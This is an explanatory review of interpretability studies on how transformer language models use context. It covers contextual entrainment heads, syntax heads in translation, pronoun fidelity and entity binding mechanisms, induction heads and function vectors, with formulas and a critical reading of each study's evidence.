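Repetition also has an effect separate from grammar. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that tokens become more probable merely because they appeared earlier in the prompt, and named this contextual entrainment. They gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models incomplete facts such as "Greece is located on the continent of", preceded by text that didn't contain the answer: a related fact ("Japan is in Asia"), a fact about a different subject, or a single random word such as "Promotion". The token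 from the context became more probable in all three settings, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

These tokens usually start with a probability between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, so a hundredfold increase brings them to between 0.1% and 10%. At the top of that range, they compete with the answer. Meaning affects the size of the increase. False statements such as "Japan is in Africa" boosted their false token more than true statements boosted their true one.

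An irrelevant sentence can also help. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". When a sentence stating that Russia's primary language is Russian came first, the model's top answers included "Spanish".

Entrainment differs from induction because an induction head needs an earlier occurrence of the current token, which a single random word doesn't provide. But both mechanisms could contribute when the context is a parallel sentence. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the word "is" has already appeared, followed by "Tokyo". A search for entrainment heads on prompts like this one could therefore also find ordinary induction heads.

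### Searching for the heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so an experimenter can't try every combination, and ablating one head at a time can miss heads that back each other up. Niu and colleagues instead used gradient descent to search for a whole set at once. Each head $i$ gets an adjustable number $l_i$ and an on/off switch $m_i$. Written so that $m_i = 1$ sets the head's output to zero, the switch works as follows:

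$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i + g_i}{\tau}\right), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i > \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tau$ is a constant, and $g_i$ is fresh random noise at each step. The noise follows a distribution that makes the probability of switching head $i$ off exactly $\sigma(l_i)$. With $l_i = 2$ the head is off about 88% of the time, and with $l_i = -2$ about 12% of the time. A hard switch has no useful gradient, so the search runs the model with $m_i$ but uses the gradient of the smooth $s_i$ to update $l_i$. It minimises

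$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{distractor}} - \ell_{\text{correct}} + \frac{\lambda}{|H|} \sum_i \sigma(l_i),$$

where $\ell$ is a token's logit and $|H|$ is the number of heads. The last term charges for the expected share of heads that are off, so the search keeps a head off only if doing so helps the correct answer against the distractor by enough to cover the charge.

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. On held-out examples, a distracting sentence raised the distractor's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 in the intact model, but only from 7.87 to 8.01 with those heads turned off. The distractor's average rank among all tokens went from 1,757th to 38th in the intact model, and from 1,707th to 1,290th with the heads off. Turning them off lowered accuracy on small tests of arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most 3 percentage points. Across 15 kinds of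 fact, the searches selected between 30 and 110 heads, or roughly 3 to 10% of the total.

### Does each kind of fact have its own heads?

Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, such as country and capital or fruit and colour, because each search returned a different set of heads. This is weak evidence, because if many heads do overlapping work, two searches can return different sets even though either set would work for both relations.

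Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this directly by moving head sets between relations. They used 19 types of relation and distractors that were true, such as the sentence about Tokyo above. Let $M$ be the logit of the correct answer minus that of the distractor. For a set of heads $S$, they define normalized recovery as

$$R_S = \frac{M_S(\text{with distractor}) - M(\text{with distractor})}{M(\text{without}) - M(\text{with distractor})},$$

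where $M_S$ is the margin after zeroing the heads in $S$. A score of 0 means that ablation did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the whole margin. Scores can exceed 1. In Niu and colleagues' capital-city test, the margin was 10.76 without the distracting sentence, 7.69 with it, and 13.20 after ablation, which gives a recovery of about 1.8. The search has no reason to stop at 1, and the extra sentence can still help the correct answer once the distractor has lost its advantage.

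Zheng and Shi ran the search separately for each relation and once on a mixture of all of them. They then ablated the top 20, 40 or 80 heads from several rankings in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Heads ablated | 20 heads | 40 heads | 80 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by searching all relations together | 0.21 | 0.72 | 1.46 |
| Found by searching the tested relation alone | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| Found most often across the separate searches | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.35 |
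| Found rarely across the separate searches | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Ablating the 80 shared heads (found by searching all relations together) worked slightly better than ablating the 80 found for the tested relation, but with 20 heads it worked worse. Of the 80 shared heads, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate searches. A relation's own set contained 33 of them on average, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Heads that rarely appeared had almost no effect, so some of the variety that Niu and colleagues saw may come from unimportant heads at the bottom of each list. Zheng and Shi replicated the main results with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and random sets of heads gave a recovery near or below zero.

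A set of heads found for one relation still worked best on that relation, with a recovery 0.51 above the average of all the sets tried on it. The shared heads aren't indispensable. Zheng and Shi grouped the relations into four families, excluded the 80 shared heads, and ablated the next 80 in each family's ranking, and the average recovery was still 0.96. Entrainment seems to depend on many partly interchangeable heads, some of which matter for nearly every relation. A head's importance varies with the relation in the prompt, but much less than the differing lists suggested.

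Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement from tokens to whole sentences. They compared the average log-probability per token of a sentence as the model's reply, with and without that sentence in the prompt. All 26 models showed the effect, although it tended to be weaker in larger ones. For repeated opinion statements, the effect fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

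For six models, Liu and Chu trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations and defined shared heads as those that at least half of the masks switched off. These made up 2 to 4% of all heads. On average, zeroing them cut the entrainment score from 2.02 to 1.11. With natural logarithms, that means each token of the repeated sentence became about 3 times as probable, instead of 7.5 times. Applying the masks for individual relations reduced the score to 0.05, while zeroing random heads left it at 2.01.

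The number of heads could explain much of the difference between this result and that of Zheng and Shi, whose 80 shared heads were about as effective as the specific ones. In a model with 1,024 heads, 2 to 4% is about 20 to 40 heads, and Zheng and Shi's most frequently found heads also achieved only partial recovery when that few were used.

Reducing entrainment raised accuracy only slightly. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence lowered average accuracy across the six models Liu and Chu tested from 77.5% to 60.7%. Zeroing the shared heads raised it to only 64.5%, and the relation-specific masks, which almost eliminated entrainment, raised it to only 62.1%. Without the distracting sentence, the same ablations lowered accuracy by 2.3 and 6.8 percentage points, respectively. So either most of the damage from irrelevant context comes from something other than entrainment, or the ablations themselves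 do enough harm to hide the benefit.

### Do syntax heads cause syntactic predictions?

Structural priming may depend on heads that already seem to track grammar, if it has its own heads at all. GPT-2 small has four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects more reliably than position alone would explain. But attention patterns don't show what a prediction depends on, and causal tests suggest such heads play a modest role at best. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021) changed subjects between singular and plural and measured how much of the effect on the verb passed through each head in GPT-2 small. The effects showed no consistent trend across sentence structures, summed to nearly zero for most of them, and may have been noise.

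Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested the four subject–verb heads more directly. They used 48 sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", each with one continuation that suits the subject ("blooming") and one that suits the other noun ("made"). At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, here "bed". They then scored the model's preference for the true subject as

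$$\sigma = \frac{p - p_{\text{bed}}}{p_{\text{flower}} - p_{\text{bed}}} .$$

Here, $p$ is the probability of "blooming" when the choice is between the two continuations, and $p_{\text{flower}}$ and $p_{\text{bed}}$ are the same probability after "The flower is" and "The bed is". If these were 0.9 and 0.1, and $p$ were 0.7, $\sigma$ would be 0.75.

The average $\sigma$ was 0.94 in the intact model and 0.72 with the heads redirected. If the prediction had depended mainly on these heads, $\sigma$ should have dropped below 0.5. Redirecting four random heads instead had a larger effect in 12% of simulations when Timkey and Linzen scored the pairs of continuations, and in 3.5% when they scored the whole next-word distribution. By the usual 5% standard, only the second result supports a special role for the original four. The intervention left the other 140 heads free to supply information about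 the subject, so the four heads may normally supply it even though the model can manage without them.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), a study of translation, offers better evidence for heads that affect sentence structure. Its experiments use pairs of unfinished translations. In one, the model is translating "I saw the green car" into French and has reached "J'ai vu la", so the next word should be the noun "voiture". In the other, it is translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch and has reached "Ik zag de", so the next word should be the adjective "rode". The experimenters copied activations from the Dutch run into the French one, one layer at a time. In Llama 3 8B, copying layer 14 shifted the prediction to "verte", the French for "green". The Dutch word order had carried over, but the Dutch language and the red chair had not. The language began to carry over at layer 17 and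 the content at layer 19.

The experimenters then copied heads one at a time from the layer where the word order changed. One head stood out in Llama 3, and one in Aya Expanse, another multilingual model. Copying either head made words that fit the Dutch order up to about three to five times as probable as copying an average head from that layer did. In mGPT, a smaller model, the effect was weaker and spread over several heads.

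To test whether these heads carry word order rather than language identity, the experimenters replaced a head's output during translation into French with its average output during translation into another language. French usually puts adjectives after nouns, as Vietnamese does, while German puts them before. Averages from languages with a different word order changed the choice between noun and adjective more than averages from languages with the same order, and neither made words of the other language much more likely. The exception was translation into German, where Llama 3 and Aya Expanse did not show the effect.

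Even copying a whole layer raised the probability of a word that fits only the new word order by no more than 0.10 on average, so calling these heads switches would overstate their effect. Each prompt also included one complete example translation, so the model may have been repeating the example's word order rather than applying its knowledge of French or Dutch grammar. If it was repeating the example, these heads would be the first known candidates for carrying structural priming. Removing the example, or giving it an unusual word order, would help distinguish these explanations.

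## How does a model keep track of which pronoun or name goes with whom?

A story opens with "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day." It then describes a customer who felt energetic because "she had slept deeply". In the last sentence, the technician said that ___ had completed the repair. The right word is "they", because the story has already used it for the technician. But a model could wrongly predict "she", the most recent pronoun, or "he", which many models associate with technicians.

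*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) named this task pronoun fidelity and introduced a dataset of over five million such stories. Across 37 model variants, adding one sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people who each completed a sample were 99.8% accurate. Some newer open models still show the drop, with one such sentence lowering accuracy from 90.4% to 48.8% in Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 93.2% to 82.0% in Qwen2.5-72B.

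Models that read only earlier text, like all those described so far, got steadily worse as Gautam and colleagues added up to five sentences about the other person, and the share of their errors that repeated that person's pronoun rose to nearly 85%. Encoder models such as BERT, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides, recovered slightly after the first such sentence, and their errors shifted towards the pronoun they would have chosen without the story. However, the right pronoun always came first in these stories, so a model that repeated the first pronoun would have scored perfectly.

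In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) tested which gender cues BERT and GPT-2 rely on when predicting a pronoun. They took Wikipedia biographies containing two to six words that reveal the subject's gender, and replaced the value vector of one such word with the corresponding vector from a version of the text with the opposite gender. BERT's confidence in the right pronoun depended most on the first cue, while GPT-2's usually depended most on later ones. All the cues in a biography agreed, so the experiment doesn't show how either model resolves conflicting cues.

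*GRUFF* (2026), a German version of the test, found that a second person still lowered accuracy sharply, even though German marks gender on more words. Most errors repeated that person's pronoun.

### Three candidate mechanisms

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, turned these patterns into three hypotheses about what happens inside a model:

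- **Binding:** the model stores the technician and "they" as a unit, and retrieves the pronoun when the technician comes up again. It answers "they".
- **Recency:** the model repeats the last pronoun in the story, whoever it belonged to. It answers "she".
- **Stereotype:** the model uses an association between the occupation and a pronoun that it learned in training. It answers "he".

Recency resembles contextual entrainment, except that it favours the latest pronoun over earlier ones.

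In OLMo-2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the "stereotype" is mostly a general preference for "he" that has little to do with the occupation. To find each model's stereotypes, Trinley and colleagues had it choose a pronoun for each occupation without giving it a story. OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse and receptionist, and Qwen2.5-7B chose "he" for all except nurse.

### Distributed alignment search

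To look for the three mechanisms, Trinley and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that replaces only part of an activation. Replacing a whole residual vector swaps everything it contains. This method searches for the directions that carry one particular piece of information. For the binding hypothesis, it works as follows:

1. Choose two stories for which the hypothesis predicts different pronouns. In the base story the technician is "they", and in the source story "she".
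2. Run the model on both and save the residual vectors at the position where the model answers, at one chosen layer.
3. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix, which describes them along new axes without changing any lengths or angles.
4. Replace some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, and rotate back.
5. Let the model continue from the altered vector, and check whether it now answers "she".
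6. Adjust the rotation to make that answer more likely, keeping the model's own weights fixed. Repeat over many pairs of stories, then test on pairs held out from training.

With $R$ for the rotation and $M$ for a mask that selects coordinates, the altered vector is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(1-M)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + M \odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. For example, let the base vector be $(3,1)$ and the source vector $(1,5)$, and suppose the pronoun lies along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$. Swapping only that part gives $(4,2)$. The result has the source's sum, 6, and keeps the base's difference, 2. Swapping either original coordinate could not have done this.

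The version that Trinley and colleagues used also learns how many coordinates to swap. For a boundary pair $c_1$ and $c_2$, the mask at coordinate $i$ is $\sigma\big(\tfrac{i-c_1}{\beta}\big)\,\sigma\big(\tfrac{c_2-i}{\beta}\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Training lowers $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1, which turns a mask with gradual edges into one that is nearly 1 between the boundaries and nearly 0 elsewhere.

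The score is the share of held-out pairs on which the altered model gives the predicted pronoun. A high score means patching the subspace is enough to change the answer. As with other patches, it doesn't show that the model normally relies on that subspace, because the search can pick out any directions that produce the right output.

### Can the three be told apart?

Trinley and colleagues built three diagnostic datasets of 14,400 examples each. In each dataset, two of the mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source story and the third predicts a different one. For instance, if the source story calls the technician "she" and never mentions a customer, binding and recency both predict "she" while stereotype predicts "he". A patch that makes the model answer "he" must be carrying the stereotype.

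They trained the search on six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families. For every mechanism in every model, they found a layer at which swapping a subspace produced the predicted pronoun at least 60% of the time. In Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 100% for binding and recency and 90% for stereotype. They also say the mechanisms sit at different depths, but they list the layers for OLMo-2-7B as 14, 14 and 16 in one place and 8, 6 and 0 in another, so this claim is uncertain.

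A stricter test is to freeze the three subspaces and try each one on every dataset. On the dataset meant to isolate recency, the recency subspace scored best in all six models, with scores from 0.68 to 0.99. On the dataset meant to isolate stereotype, the stereotype subspace scored best in four models and the binding subspace in two. The scores of these two subspaces were within 0.07 of each other in four models. On the dataset meant to isolate binding, the binding subspace didn't score best in any model.

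So there is good evidence for a separate recency mechanism, but not for a binding mechanism separate from stereotype. Trinley and colleagues reach much the same view and describe binding and stereotype as overlapping. The overlap would make sense if later layers use the pronoun associated with the technician, whether that association came from the story or from training. The story would then change the association that a single mechanism uses, rather than activate a second mechanism. But this can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't fit the two models that prefer "he" for all or nearly all occupations.

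### A mixture of the three

Trinley and colleagues then modelled the pronoun choice as a weighted vote. If binding predicts pronoun $b$, recency predicts $r$ and stereotype predicts $s$, the score of pronoun $a$ is

$$\text{logit}(a) = w_{\text{bind}}\,\mathbf{1}[a=b] + w_{\text{rec}}[r]\,\mathbf{1}[a=r] + w_{\text{ster}}[s]\,\mathbf{1}[a=s],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for every pronoun, so there are seven weights in total. They fitted these to the pronoun probabilities of ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, measured after patching whole residual vectors. The subspaces from the search play no part in this step except to indicate which layer to patch in the smaller models.

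The abstract reports that the mixture predicts 91 to 99.5% of model behaviour. This is not a percentage of correct predictions. It is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a p_a \log_2 \frac{p_a}{m_a} + \tfrac12 \sum_a q_a \log_2 \frac{q_a}{m_a}, \qquad m_a = \tfrac12(p_a+q_a).$$

When there are only three options, poor predictions can still score highly on this measure. If a model gives "they", "she" and "he" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the mixture predicts 30%, 60% and 10%, the similarity is 0.93 even though the mixture ranks the wrong pronoun first. Predicting one third for each pronoun would score 0.92.

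The comparisons between mixtures are more informative than the headline figure. Dropping binding changed the similarity by at most 0.024 in any model, and in OLMo-2-13B it raised the similarity by 0.022. Dropping a term can't improve the fit on the same data if the original weights were the best ones, so differences of this size may be noise. In most models, the similarity fell furthest when both recency and stereotype were dropped. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.915 to 0.700. Trinley and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on these two shortcuts. That may be too strong, since binding overlaps with stereotype and one term can stand in for the other. Some of these models also answer correctly about 80% of the time with a second person in the story, which is hard to explain if they make little use of the story's own link between person and pronoun.

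### Two copying routes

To find the heads involved, Trinley and colleagues put the sentences about the technician and the customer in both orders, so that the most recent pronoun was the customer's in one version and the technician's in the other. They swapped each head's output at the final position between the two versions and ranked heads by how much the swap changed the probability of a pronoun. Then they zeroed the top heads on 50 new stories.

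One set of heads seems to copy the pronoun attached to the occupation. Zeroing 11 of them lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16 in OLMo-2-1B and from 0.80 to 0.16 in OLMo-2-7B. Both results are well below the one third expected from guessing, so the models had started to favour a wrong pronoun. Zeroing 29 such heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.30. Zeroing random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.07. The effect was smaller in Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.86, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was no larger than for random heads.

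The other set of heads copies recent pronouns regardless of whom they refer to, and in most models this work seems to be spread across many heads. In OLMo-2-13B, zeroing 61 of them lowered accuracy only from 0.68 to 0.64. In two models, zeroing such heads *raised* accuracy, by at least 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.46 to 0.90 in Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that the two routes compete, and that removing one lets the other determine the answer. The Qwen result came from zeroing a single head, which doesn't fit the description of this route as spread across many.

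The head selection method is a weak point. A head that always copied the technician's pronoun would write much the same thing in both orders, so swapping its output would reveal little. The experiment also doesn't test stereotype separately. Trinley and colleagues assign it to the same route as binding because both connect an occupation to a pronoun and their subspaces overlap.

### Ann, pie and jam

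These stories have at most two people. In longer texts, a model may have to keep track of dozens of names and what belongs to each, a problem researchers call entity binding. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that the model marks each group (a name and what belongs to it) with an order ID and uses that ID to look back for the answer.

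Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this still works with more groups. They compared three ways in which a model could retrieve the answer, using pairs of prompts like these:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
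| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The answer to the original prompt is "tea". The experimenters took the residual vector at the last token of the second prompt, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original. What the model answers next depends on what that vector contains:

- With **positional** retrieval, it contains "the second group". The second group in the original prompt is Joe's, so the model answers "jam".
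- With **lexical** retrieval, it contains "the thing that goes with Ann". In the original prompt, Ann goes with "ale".
- With **reflexive** retrieval, it contains a pointer to the word "pie" itself. The model finds "pie" in the original prompt and answers "pie", although there it belongs to Pete.

Reflexive retrieval solves a problem that arises because each position in the model can't use later text. In "Ann loves ale", the position of "ale" can store the fact that ale goes with Ann, but the position of "Ann" can't, because ale hasn't appeared yet. To answer "Who loves ale?", the model seems to store a pointer to Ann at "ale", retrieve it when the question mentions ale, and follow it back to "Ann".

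Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the vector contains the finished answer "pie" or a pointer to it. They changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which the original prompt never mentions. If the vector already contained the answer, the same patch should have made the model answer "cod". It didn't, but patching one layer later did. The vector at the earlier layer apparently held a pointer to something that the original prompt didn't contain.

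### More names, less reliance on position

With 20 groups in the prompt, the positional mechanism almost alone determined Gemma-2-2B's answers for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others came from a group near the right position, which suggests that the model tracked position only roughly there. Most of the rest followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism. The model relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, and more on the lexical one when it came last.

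The pattern held in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and in two of these models on all ten tasks. It also survived random changes in wording. To describe it precisely, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the answer from group $i$ the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_R].$$

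Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms pick out. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$ whose width depends on the position, and the other two are single spikes. The fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again at the end.

On test data, the formula's Jensen–Shannon similarity to the model's probabilities was 0.95 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.92 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B. A uniform guess over the 20 groups scored 0.50, a purely positional account scored 0.44, and a version that kept all three mechanisms but replaced the bell curve with a spike scored 0.85. These baselines give a sense of scale, which makes this a much stronger result than the similar figure for pronouns on the same measure.

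The weakening in the middle depends mainly on the number of groups in the list, rather than the length of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with sentences that contain nothing to keep track of, such as "this is a known fact", until each was as long as the list of 20. The results for the padded lists were almost the same as for unpadded lists with the same number of groups.

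That conclusion holds for moderate lengths. The balance stayed nearly the same when filler made the text ten times as long, but with more filler the lexical mechanism weakened. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

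The number of pairs a model can keep track of varies widely. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave 29 usable open models lists of names with assigned tasks and recorded the list length at which recall had fallen halfway to chance. That length ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, with a median of 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for newer ones. In the Pythia family it stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't guarantee that a model can track more pairs.

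### When the pairs change

Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and later in the text the contents of R and S are swapped. The model can't edit what it stored at "rabbit" and "sock", because those words come before the swap. It could build a new list of contents when it reaches the swap, or store the swap and apply it only when asked about a box.

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found evidence for the second option. They patched residual vectors in Gemma-2-9B and saw that the answer "sock" came fairly directly from the place where the text first mentioned it, not through an updated vector for Box R. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and had its strongest effect at the final token, where the model answers. When they kept only 38 of the model's 672 heads and replaced the others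 with averages, accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of the same size.

One group of these heads selects a position in the text without carrying the object found there. Oh and Demberg replaced these heads' attention pattern with the one from a prompt whose answer was in a different position. The logit of the object at that position in the original prompt rose by 6.79. When the other prompt differed only in its objects, the logit of the other prompt's answer rose by 0.26. The Mary and John circuit has the same division of labour, with inhibition heads signalling a position and other heads copying the name.

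### One person or two?

Sometimes the model must also determine how many people a pronoun should refer to. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a natural continuation is "them". If "her sister" is replaced with "her bike", it is "her". In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) first measured what makes a plural pronoun more likely. According to their regression, the plural was 33 percentage points more likely than the singular after "Mary and David". Changing "and" to "with" made the singular more likely by 34 points, and changing "David" to "her bike" made it more likely by 53. Psycholinguists have found similar preferences in people.

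They then patched activations from the bike sentences into the sister sentences in Qwen3-1.7B, using 300 sentences of each kind. Two heads in layer 23 had the largest effect. At the last word before the pronoun, these heads attend to both Mary and the sister when "them" is likely, but mainly to Mary in the bike sentences. Replacing their keys and values at "sister" sharply reduced the probability of "them", but replacing their queries had no effect. The earlier text therefore acts through the keys and values these heads read at the second noun, whereas in the Mary and John circuit it acted through the queries of the final heads.

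A head in layer 17 seems to supply part of that information. It attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", but only as far as "her" when a bike follows "her", and hardly at all to the second person when the text uses "with". Dang and colleagues propose that this head identifies which people form a group. The patching supports some role for the head, but the attention they describe is from the last word of the sentence, and the head would have to write at "sister" to affect the later heads' values there. They also identified a head in layer 13 that attends from each pronoun to the person it refers to. The same attention patterns appeared in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 medium. Their account leaves out the feedforward layers, although a late one strongly affected the result.

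### Switching or mixing?

These results could mean that a model switches from one mechanism to another when the context changes, or that it runs all of them at once and the context changes how much each one contributes. We can't tell which from the model's answers alone, because a small change in the contributions can change the answer. Suppose binding adds 2.5 to the logit of "they", recency adds 2 to "she" and stereotype adds 1 to "he". The probabilities are 55%, 33% and 12%. If more sentences about the customer raise recency's contribution to 3, "she" leads with 57% and "they" has 35%. The model seems to have switched to recency, but binding still adds 2.5 to "they".

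A well-fitting mixture doesn't show that the model blends position and name within a single prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted their mixture to averages over 150 patched prompts for each combination of groups. If the model answered purely by position on half of those prompts and purely by name on the other half, the average would still look like an even blend.

Experiments that disable one mechanism are better evidence, and they support mixing. In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, the patched vector referred to a person or thing that wasn't in the original prompt, so the lexical or reflexive pointer had no target. The model then answered by position, with the usual imprecision in the middle of the list. The positional signal must already have been in the vector, even though another mechanism would normally have outweighed it. Disabling one recency head raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy,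 which also supports mixing unless other heads compensated. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also found separate subspaces for order and for names within the queries and keys, which would let one attention score combine both.

The best evidence for something like switching comes from an older study of a different pronoun problem. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", the pronoun means Paul, but if the last word is "available", it means George. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) replaced the pronoun with a blank and swapped activations between 200 such pairs of sentences in ALBERT, an encoder model. They compared these with versions in which only grammar determined the answer. For example, if "they" tried to call George,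 "weren't" points to "they" and "wasn't" points to George. The grammatical cue went almost directly from the verb to the blank. The meaning of "successful" spread first to other words, then to the two names, and reached the blank later.

Even there, the two routes shared some heads. One of these heads carried information from the verb to the blank in the grammatical sentences, and from "successful" to places such as the comma in the others. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so this head could do different things at different depths. Here, the context changed what information the head moved and where, as well as how much the head mattered.

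## How do examples in the prompt set up a task?

A language model that reads "hot: cold, wet: dry, big:" will usually continue with "small". If it reads "hot: chaud, wet: mouillé, big:" instead, it will usually continue with "grand". The weights and the last word are the same in both cases, so the examples must have changed how the model processes "big". Researchers call this in-context learning. They call a prompt with a few such examples few-shot, and one with none zero-shot.

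There are two main accounts of how examples in the prompt set up a task. In one, induction heads find an earlier case that resembles the current one and copy what followed it. In the other, a small set of heads uses the examples to compute a vector that makes later layers perform the task.

### Induction

Induction heads that matched only exact repeats of the current token would get "big:" wrong, because "cold" and "dry" followed the earlier colons. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that the same heads in large models also match loosely. If B followed A earlier in the text and something similar to A now appears, these heads make something similar to B a more likely prediction. The paper hypothesized that this mechanism accounts for most in-context learning.

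Researchers usually look for induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of $N$ tokens twice in a row. They then average the attention that each token in the second copy pays to the token that came next in the first copy. In the version that Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use, a head's induction score is

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1},$$

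where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Take the sequence "fox cup red fox cup red". If the second "fox" puts 0.9 of its attention on the first "cup", and the second "cup" puts 0.7 on the first "red", the score is 0.8. The score covers only where the head attends. Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to.

One measure of in-context learning uses the model's loss, which is the negative log-probability it assigns to the token that comes next. The measure is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. If these were 2.6 and 3.0, the result would be −0.4, meaning that the model predicts better when it has more earlier text to use.

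Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and a loss-based measure of how much the model benefits from extra text improved sharply in the same period. When they altered the architecture to change when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduced the benefit of extra text. For large models, they acknowledged having only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most of this benefit.

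### Function vectors

The second account comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. One of their models was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads. For the antonym task, their procedure works like this:

1. Write many prompts that each list several antonym pairs and end with a new word, such as "hot: cold, wet: dry, big:". Keep the ones that the model answers correctly.
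2. Record each head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts. The new word differs from prompt to prompt, so the average mostly reflects what the prompts have in common, which is the task.
3. Shuffle the answers within each prompt, as in "hot: dry, wet: cold, big:", so that the examples no longer show a consistent relationship.
4. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 2, and record how much the probability of "small" rises.
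5. Repeat this for every head, over many prompts and tasks, and select the ten heads with the largest average effect.
6. Add up these ten heads' average outputs on the antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
7. Give the model a new word without any examples, such as "fast:". Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, and check whether the model answers "slow".

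In symbols, the effect of head $h$ in step 4 and the function vector $v_t$ for task $t$ are

$$\text{CIE}_h = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p), \qquad v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t} .$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is the head's average output on task $t$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If "small" has a probability of 5% on the shuffled prompt and 12% after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.07. The selection averages this effect over all tasks, so the same ten heads supply the vectors for antonyms, French translation and capital cities, but their outputs differ from task to task.

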